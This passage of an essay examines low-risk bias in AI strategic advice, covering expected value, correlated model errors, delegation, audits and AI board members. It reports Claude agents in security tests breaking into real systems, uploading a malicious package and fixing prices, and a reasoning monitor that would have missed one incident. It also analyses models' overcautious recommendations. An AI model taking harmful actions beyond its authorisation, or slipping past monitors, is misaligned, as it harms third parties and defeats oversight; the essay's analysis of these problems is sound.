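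Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace such caution to a habit of treating every decision as unique. People who look at one project in isolation are too cautious because they overlook how gains elsewhere would offset its losses. The same habit makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they rely on their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. Thaler cites a survey in which people starting businesses typically put their chance of success at 90%, when the true figure was more like 40% to 50%.

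Excessive caution and overoptimism can cancel out. The successor product breaks even at a one-in-three chance of success. Suppose the true chance is 40%. A manager who requires at least a 50% chance, but overestimates this one at 55%, will rightly fund the product. A model that had picked up the same threshold but correctly estimated the chance at 40% would refuse. Better forecasts can therefore lead to worse decisions if the excessive caution remains.

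It is risky to judge a model by whether it agrees with experienced managers. Managers may be cautious to protect their bonuses and jobs, and a model may have learned to repeat that caution from business writing even though it has neither.

### When caution is right

The ten projects look very different to a small firm. Suppose a firm has $0.9m in reserve and can't borrow, so that losing $1m would close it, and that the firm is worth $5m to its owners as a going business. Failure now costs them the whole firm, and the expected value of a single project is

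0.5 × $2m − 0.5 × $5m = −$1.5m.

A risk-neutral owner would refuse the proposal unless the firm were worth less than $2m. Anyone who counts only the $1m written in the proposal would mistake the refusal for risk aversion.

Having ten projects doesn't solve the problem if the firm has to take them one after another. Half the time the first project fails, which closes the firm. If the first succeeds, the firm can survive two losses in a row but not three. It has about a 60% chance of closing by the tenth project, and about five in six of those closures come at the first. A large company with the same ten projects would have a 17% chance of losing money overall.

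Rabin and Bazerman urge managers to ignore most risks, but they accept some caution when the firm's existence is at stake. They present this partly as a concession to the political realities between owners and managers. A stronger reason is that if closing the firm destroys $5m of value, even a shareholder who owns hundreds of other firms is worse off on average.

Pooling also fails when projects succeed or fail together. Suppose all ten projects sell to the same market. If the market does well, each has an 80% chance of success, and if it does badly, each has a 20% chance. If both cases are equally likely, each project still has a 50% chance of success overall, and the expected gain is still $5m. But the chance of losing money overall rises from 17% to 44%. If all ten depended on a single event, the company would have a 50% chance of losing $10m. Rabin and Bazerman make the same exception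 for an insurer that covers many homes in the path of one hurricane. A model that is given one proposal at a time can't account for such overlaps unless the manager describes the company's other projects.

Waiting can be worth more than acting when the firm can't get its money back. Suppose the successor has an even chance of bringing in $30m. Spending the $10m now has an expected value of

0.5 × $30m − $10m = $5m.

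Alternatively, the firm could spend a year and $1m on a trial that shows for certain whether customers want the product, then invest only if they do. Ignoring interest, that plan is worth

0.5 × ($30m − $10m) − $1m = $9m.

A risk-neutral manager would run the trial, even though investing at once is also profitable on average. The trial is better because it avoids the $10m loss when the product has no buyers. If the firm could recover its $10m after a failure, investing at once would be worth $10m and the trial would be a waste.

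Waiting can also lose the firm customers. If a competitor took enough of them during the year that success brought in $18m instead of $30m, the trial plan would be worth only $3m. Waiting is better here as long as a successful product still brings in more than $22m. Waiting is worth nothing if the firm learns nothing useful during the year. In the battery simulation, a manager who waited for the old product's decline to appear in the accounts learned of it too late to develop the new one. A model that recommends waiting should therefore be able to specify what the firm will learn, when, and which findings would change the decision.

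An adviser may also be cautious because nobody has described the firm's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that its owners have decided to accept. Suppose some of the firms asking a model about the $2m-or-$1m project are large and others are like the small firm worth $5m, and the model cannot tell which are which. Recommending the project gains a large firm $0.5m on average and costs a small one $1.5m, so advising every firm against it is better only if more than a quarter of them are small. If the small firms were worth $20m each, that threshold would fall to just over 5%. A cautious default can therefore be reasonable, depending on the mix of firms asking. The model could do better than either default by asking whether the firm could survive losing $1m.

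### When many firms use the same model

An overcautious model can lead thousands of firms to make the same mistake, while an overcautious manager affects only one. Suppose 1,000 companies each have ten of the independent projects, and each turns one down on a model's advice. Each company loses $0.5m on average, which adds up to $500m across all of them. A single company would be unlikely to notice its loss, because its results from ten projects typically vary by almost $5m from luck alone.

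When managers decide independently, it is more likely that at least one of them will try a new idea. If ten managers each have a 20% chance of funding an unproven technology, the chance that none of them funds it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If all ten follow a single answer from one model, with the same 20% chance of favoring the investment, the chance that none of them funds it is 80%. Varied human errors still cost money, because one firm's reckless investment doesn't compensate for another's missed opportunity.

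Shared advice would also weaken the argument that shareholders can spread their risk. An investor with shares in ten competitors gains little protection if all ten make the same bet. This applies to bold advice as much as cautious advice, because if all ten firms expand at once, they can all run out of cash.

There is good evidence that copies of one model make similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Ten honest agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a market, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

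Switching to another developer's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The study suggests possible causes, including overlapping training text and similar training on human feedback.

These correlations probably overstate how far the models share blind spots. In the study, an error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, without having misjudged anything. The correlations would be more informative if compared with those between human forecasters who had answered the same questions separately.

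In theory, shared judgement can also do harm even when it is good. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a common scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall than independent, less precise judgements would. This happens because the failures coincide.

Whether firms that use the same models are becoming more alike is still speculation. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) predicts that they will develop similar blind spots even if they have different data, which would make whole industries more vulnerable to shocks, but it offers no measurements. The forecasting studies tested only models. The either-or questions provide slightly more direct evidence, since several developers' models gave most firms the same strategic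 advice, but managers may ignore advice or combine it with what they know. Firms also copied each other and hired the same consultants long before language models existed, so a study of convergence would have to compare similar firms before and after they began using a model, and check whether their investments became more alike than those of firms that didn't.

### A test for calling a safe choice a bias

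A safe choice is evidence of a low-risk bias only if the firm's goals are on record, including its time horizon and the largest loss its owners would accept.

The person judging the choice and the model making it should also be working from the same probabilities and payoffs. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* opens with a company choosing between two investments that have the same chance of total failure. It can invest $20m for an expected return of $30m over three years, or $40m for an expected return of $100m over five years. If the returns include the original investment, they amount to about 14% a year for the smaller project and 20% for the larger. Pessimism about failure can't explain a preference for the smaller project. A need for cash could, since the larger project reduces earnings more in its early years, so whether the smaller one is a mistake still depends on the firm's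 goals.

Finally, the shortfall has to be consistent. Even an unbiased adviser makes mistakes, but it should be too cautious about as often as it is too risky. A firm could test a model on 40 decisions, half of which call for the safe option under the firm's stated goals and half for the risky one. Suppose the model got 12 wrong, and in 10 of those it chose the safe option when it should have chosen the risky one. An adviser equally prone to both mistakes would make 10 or more of its 12 errors in that direction only about 2% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

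Results are a poor way to judge whether a low-risk choice was a mistake, because a failed investment appears in the accounts and a missed opportunity usually doesn't. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler warns that after a risky investment fails, the people who approved it tend to remember that they never liked it. He recommends writing down the goals and assumptions before the decision. A firm could use the same record to check whether a model's safe recommendation followed from what the firm had told it.

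By this standard, GPT-4.1 was biased in the token gamble if the goal was to get more tokens, because it had the odds and still chose too cautiously over repeated offers. The evidence that GPT-5 was biased in the battery simulation is weaker, because the model had neither the owners' goal nor the odds to work from.

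## Which strategic decisions can be delegated, and with what checks?

A firm can reasonably delegate a decision to a model if it can score the model's earlier decisions, limit the damage from a bad one, state what it wants, and name a person who is accountable for the result. Few strategic decisions meet all four conditions, but many of the steps leading up to them do.

### Two ladders

The four conditions come from Csaszar and colleagues, who describe the difficulty of a task and the AI's freedom in doing it as two separate ladders. The first, the reasoning ladder, ranks tasks by how much thinking about cause and effect they need. The table applies it to the firm with the ageing product.

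| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if things continue? | How fast will sales of the old product fall? |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do something familiar? | How many customers would a 10% price cut keep? |
| 3. Extrapolation | What if we tried something that has worked elsewhere? | Could we rent the product out, as firms in another industry do? |
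| 4. New model | What would make a new kind of business possible? | Could the successor create a market that nobody serves yet? |

A pattern that is good enough for prediction can mislead a firm about the effect of an intervention. In one example, the delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with coupons buy more, and decide to hand out coupons freely. But coupons cause only some customers to buy, so the company should target those customers.

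The autonomy ladder runs from analyst to strategic executive. In principle, a task from any level of the reasoning ladder can be delegated at any level of autonomy if the four conditions hold. A model that resets the old product's price every day is scored every evening, has a clear target, and can lose only so much before someone steps in. If a model buys a competitor, no one can score the decision for years, and the firm can't undo it. Csaszar and colleagues therefore expect AI to enter strategy where people can best measure its performance, even if the reasoning there is shallow. They point to speech recognition, which improved when engineers optimised measured accuracy instead of building in linguists' theories.

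A firm that delegates whatever it can measure will mostly delegate decisions about exploiting its existing business, because that business produces results sooner and in more detail than a new one. This does no harm if managers spend the time they save on the new business, but it makes excessive caution worse if money goes to whichever decisions have good scores. In another paper in the same journal issue, Neshenko and Ryall describe how competing AI systems that learn from feedback over a limited horizon may even settle into patterns in which innovation stops.

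### Can strategy be made easier to check?

In the same issue, *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of seven scholars. One of them, Felipe Csaszar, proposes three kinds of measurement that would let AI learn strategy. Researchers could score its predictions about events such as product launches, as in the Kickstarter tournament. Experts could rate AI's plans against people's, with the aim of getting AI to outperform people, not just match them. And researchers could test a model for the qualities a board considers in a chief executive, including attitude to risk.

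Teppo Felin cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who had adopted machine learning and similar tools. He and Holweg had earlier argued that AI only looks backwards. The investors in the study got better at predicting outcomes that followed historical patterns, but became less likely to fund the unusual companies that occasionally succeed on a huge scale. The result may not apply to chatbots giving strategic advice, which the study didn't cover, but it shows how choices can get worse even as some predictions measurably improve.

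Suppose one fund puts $1m into each of ten familiar start-ups, and five double in value while the rest fail. The fund ends with $10m, the same amount it invested. Another fund puts $1m into each of ten unusual start-ups, and ends with $30m because one grows thirtyfold while the other nine fail. A model scored on how many of its picks succeed would learn to invest like the first fund. Better measurement helps only if the firm measures the outcome it wants, and Csaszar and colleagues themselves warn that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

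Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, doubts that a suitable measure exists for the largest decisions. A firm that has run hundreds of marketing campaigns can train a model on what worked, but for a major innovation it isn't clear what the right answers in the training data would be. Mari Sako, who studies the professions, compares strategists with doctors, who diagnose, reason and treat. Sako thinks that AI can do much of the diagnosis, but that deciding on a treatment takes judgement about the particular case.

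Karim Lakhani argues that AI should be compared with real executives, who work from flawed information and rules of thumb, and not with an ideal strategist, as sceptics do. In his group's experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20% worse on tasks outside them. Newer models have different limits, but a manager still can't tell just by reading a fluent answer whether the task was within them.

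Csaszar's argument is stronger for decisions that a firm makes often, and Hullman's is stronger for those it makes once. Each decision also includes both recurring and one-off steps.

### From framing to choosing

The manager's question about how to divide $20m already assumes that the firm will develop the successor alone, with this year's money, when it could also license the design or find a partner. Sako argues that people have to define the problem before AI starts searching for solutions, because a model will search efficiently for answers to the wrong question. Hullman thinks models can help by pointing out gaps in a vague problem, though she also cites research showing that they can be surprisingly poor at noticing missing information. A firm can ask a model for five other ways to put the question, but a person who knows why the firm exists should pick one.

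Generating options is easier to delegate, because a bad option does little harm until somebody chooses it. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam had people and eight models match business problems with similar cases, in a study that Csaszar and colleagues summarise. The models missed few useful matches but suggested many that didn't fit, whereas people rarely made false matches but often missed useful ones. A firm can therefore let the model write the long list and have people strike out the bad matches.

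A low-risk bias can enter at this step unnoticed. Several studies that Hullman cites found models' ideas less novel and more incremental than people's. If the model lists only small changes to the old product, such as a cheaper or slightly better version, even a bold manager choosing from that list will make a low-risk choice. Managers can guard against this by writing down their own options before they see the model's, and by asking the model for at least two that would change what the firm sells.

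Forecasting is the task best suited to delegation because most forecasts turn out right or wrong by a known date, so the firm can measure their accuracy. Besides the Kickstarter results, a study by Kumar and colleagues found that machine-learning models trained on past deals can outperform human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market will react to an acquisition. But the forecasting company FutureSearch reports that language-model agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 tended to consider the most extreme version of an event, explain correctly why it was unlikely, and then assign that low probability to every version. One agent put the chance of an attack on Venezuela at 15%, for reasons that mostly applied to a very serious attack. A CIA drone then hit an empty dock, which counted as an attack.

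Such an agent might interpret "Will the successor succeed?" as asking whether it will replace the old product altogether, and answer 15%. The firm only needs the successor to bring in more than the $10m it costs. The manager should explicitly ask how likely it is to bring in more than $10m, and then ask how many outcomes short of replacing the old product would also meet that threshold.

People should make the final choice when it is large and hard to reverse, because such a choice fails the first two conditions and somebody has to answer for it. Aaron Chatterji, who was OpenAI's chief economist when the debate appeared but wrote as a Duke University professor, expects AI to do many of a strategist's tasks, with a human still accountable for whether the strategy works. Small, repeated choices can be delegated within limits. For example, a firm could let a model move up to $200,000 a month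 between research projects inside a fixed total, and have a person review the moves every quarter. The model could then misplace at most $600,000 before a review.

### Carrying out and reviewing

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Programmers find out quickly whether a program runs, but a firm that lets an agent negotiate with suppliers gets much weaker feedback.

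In an Anthropic experiment reported by The Decoder, AI agents traded goods on people's behalf. Agents using the weaker model, Haiku, got worse prices than those using Opus. The people they represented didn't notice, and rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with the stronger agent. Of 28 people who had used both, 11 preferred the run with Haiku. A manager's satisfaction with an agent is therefore poor evidence that it did well. Comparing its prices with what other buyers paid would be a better check.

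An agent may also act less carefully than it talks. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that a chatbot's effects mostly pass through a person who decides what to do with its answer, whereas an agent acts directly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to do harm to finish the task. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

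In another case from the assessment, closer to business, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated company, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A manager who asked it about price-fixing would have received the right advice but learned little about how it would act as an agent.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but 30% is still far too often for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

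None of the instructions in these incidents specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of Claude Opus 4.7's run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour until the evidence was unmistakable. So a firm should write down what its agent may not do, and also make the worst actions impossible, for example by requiring a human signature on any contract above a set sum.

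Whoever reviews a business agent should also check its payments and contracts before reading its explanation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

### Do the usual remedies work?

In the battery simulation, telling the models what the firm wanted did little to correct the newest models' excessive caution and made some lighter ones overspend on the new technology. The form of the instruction may matter. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025), most models favoured an equal split when asked to divide money with others. Hiding the social context of the game reliably moved them towards maximising their payoff, while giving them a persona had less effect. If this carries over to strategy, stating the goal plainly is more effective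 than telling the model to "act like a bold chief executive".

Even careful instructions leave gaps. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests that brought principles in developers' guidelines for models into conflict, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. A board's one-page statement of risk appetite won't be any clearer, especially if it uses phrases like "moderate risk". Numbers leave less room for interpretation. The firm with the ageing product could write: "Maximise what the company will be worth in eight years. Reject any plan with more than a 5% chance of running out of cash. Ignore risk on losses below $1m."

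Some experiments support having a model argue for each option separately. James Evans, a sociologist in the strategy debate, reports that people who got one polished AI answer felt confident but were bad at telling true information from false. They did much better with an AI that openly took a side, whether for or against their own view, though they felt less confident. With two AIs arguing opposite sides, they judged better and also had a more accurate sense of their own performance. The task was to judge facts, and strategic choices are harder to score. Still, the method takes little effort, and it makes the model present the best case for the option it would have rejected.

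Reversing the order of the options shows whether a model's answer depends on their position, but a model may choose the low-risk option in both orders, so this is only a minimum test.

Combining several models can make a bias worse. Suppose three models each wrongly choose the safe option in 80% of the cases where the bold one is right, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will be wrong in

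0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of those cases.

If three models were each wrong 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong 21.6% of the time. Voting reduces errors when each model is right more often than not, but increases them when each is usually wrong. Models from different developers may not disagree enough for voting to help. In a small, exploratory test, Gundlach (2026), *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked several models about AI strategy and the long-term future, including how to run an AI company, and found their preferences surprisingly similar. Zhang and colleagues, however, found distinct priorities among models from four developers, so a firm has to check whether the models it combines differ on its own kind of question.

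Gemini's advice on invented business cases got higher grades when ambiguities were cleared up first, but nobody has shown that this leads to better decisions. Models can overlook missing information, so a person should list the facts every briefing must contain, such as the time horizon, the cash reserve, the firm's other projects and what it is prepared to cut.

### An audit with 40 cases

A firm can check whether a remedy works by running the 40-case test for low-risk bias before and after applying it. The bold option is better by the firm's own criteria in 20 of the cases, and the safe option is better in the other 20. The finance team should work out the right answers from the stated goal, odds and payoffs before anyone runs the model. Past decisions are a good source of cases, as long as the team ignores how they turned out.

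The table shows three possible results. Model C could be model A after somebody rewrote the instructions to make it bolder.

| | Wrongly safe, out of 20 | Wrongly bold, out of 20 | Right, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 1 | 23 |
| Model B | 9 | 8 | 23 |
| Model C | 2 | 15 | 23 |

Model A, Model B and Model A with new instructions are each right in 23 of 40 cases, so accuracy alone can't tell them apart. Model A has a strong low-risk bias, since chance would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 7,000 tests. Model B gives mediocre advice but has no clear bias. The new instructions have replaced Model A's low-risk bias with a high-risk one.

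Model A may still be the most useful of the three. It recommended the bold option five times and was right four times, while Model B's bold recommendations were right in 11 of 19 cases. A manager should therefore take a bold recommendation from Model A seriously. Model A's safe recommendations were right in 19 of 35 cases, little better than a coin toss.

The cost of each type of mistake also matters. Suppose a missed opportunity costs the firm $2m and a bad gamble costs $10m. Model A's errors then cost 16 × $2m + 1 × $10m = $42m, model B's cost $98m and model C's cost $154m. If the two costs were swapped, A would be the most expensive at $162m and C the cheapest at $50m. A firm that could barely survive a bad gamble might therefore keep model A despite its bias toward low-risk choices.

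To make the result more reliable, the firm should present the two options in each case in both orders. It should also count "do both" answers and refusals separately, so that a model can't pass by never choosing. It should hold back half the cases to check any new instructions, since staff could otherwise adjust the wording until the model passes on those particular cases. Twenty cases of each kind give only a rough estimate, and Model A's true rate of wrongly safe answers could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

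The firm should also repeat some cases with surveys and sales figures in place of the stated odds, because a model that calculates well from given odds may still be poor at estimating them. A board could ask for the results before it grants a model any authority. Csaszar and colleagues call for "agent scorecards" of this kind, which would show directors an AI's risk appetite and biases.

### Who answers for the decision?

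Company law generally lets directors delegate the running of a business but keeps them responsible for overseeing it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Its law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from experts chosen with reasonable care. British law requires a company to have at least one human director and every director to exercise independent judgement. These rules assume human advisers. A director who approved an acquisition because a chatbot recommended it would therefore probably be in a weaker position than one who relied on a report from a finance chief who had used the same chatbot and checked its work.

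Responsibility becomes harder to enforce when a chief executive consults an AI model in private. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) analyse this with an economic model in which a board both advises the chief executive and decides whether to replace them. Asking the board for help reveals weakness. Chief executives would stop asking if the board always dismissed weak ones, so shareholders do better with a somewhat lenient board. When chief executives can get help from AI without revealing anything, the board has to be even more lenient to keep them asking it for advice.

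In the simplest version, the chance that the board replaces a chief executive who turns out to need help is

π = 2c(1 − η − κ) / (B(1 + κ)).

Here c is the effort it takes to find a deal, B is what keeping the job is worth to the chief executive, and η is the chance that helping distracts the board from other duties and eliminates the gain. The last term, κ, is the chance that AI solves a problem the chief executive can't. With the values in the paper's charts (c = 0.02, B = 0.048, η = 0.4), π is 50% without AI. If AI can solve a fifth of those problems, π falls to about 28%, and the firm keeps more weak chief executives.

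These numbers are illustrative and not based on data from real boards. The firm also gains if AI mainly makes the chief executive more skilled, even though the board again becomes more lenient. Giving directors their own AI offsets part of the effect, but reverses it only if AI helps them considerably more than it helps the chief executive. The argument assumes that the chief executive consults AI secretly, so a firm could require that AI advice on major decisions be included in the board papers, though a chief executive afraid of dismissal might ignore the rule. The model also leaves out a possible benefit of a more lenient board. Managers turn down good projects partly because they could lose their jobs if the projects fail, and leniency could reduce that fear.

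Some executives would welcome AI on the board. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* mentions a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% thought AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone furthest. Its *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI, an AI system with voting rights that analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan) describes the first meeting in which SKAI took part, where the board discussed the fund's nine-month results and large infrastructure projects.

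The regional news outlet Fergana asked whether the appointment would help the fund or was just a publicity stunt. SKAI has some formal power, but not much. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members, so if everyone votes, it can turn a 4–3 majority into a tie. The announcement called SKAI "independent", but the fund lists only four independent directors, all of them people. Because SKAI draws on 17 years of the board's decisions, it may also repeat the board's past attitude to risk.

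SKAI received its vote before it had taken part in any meetings, so it had no track record as a director. Unlike a human director, it can't lose fees, its reputation or a lawsuit for backing a reckless investment, so responsibility for its vote falls on whoever put it on the board. The government of Kazakhstan, as the fund's sole shareholder, decides who sits on the board.
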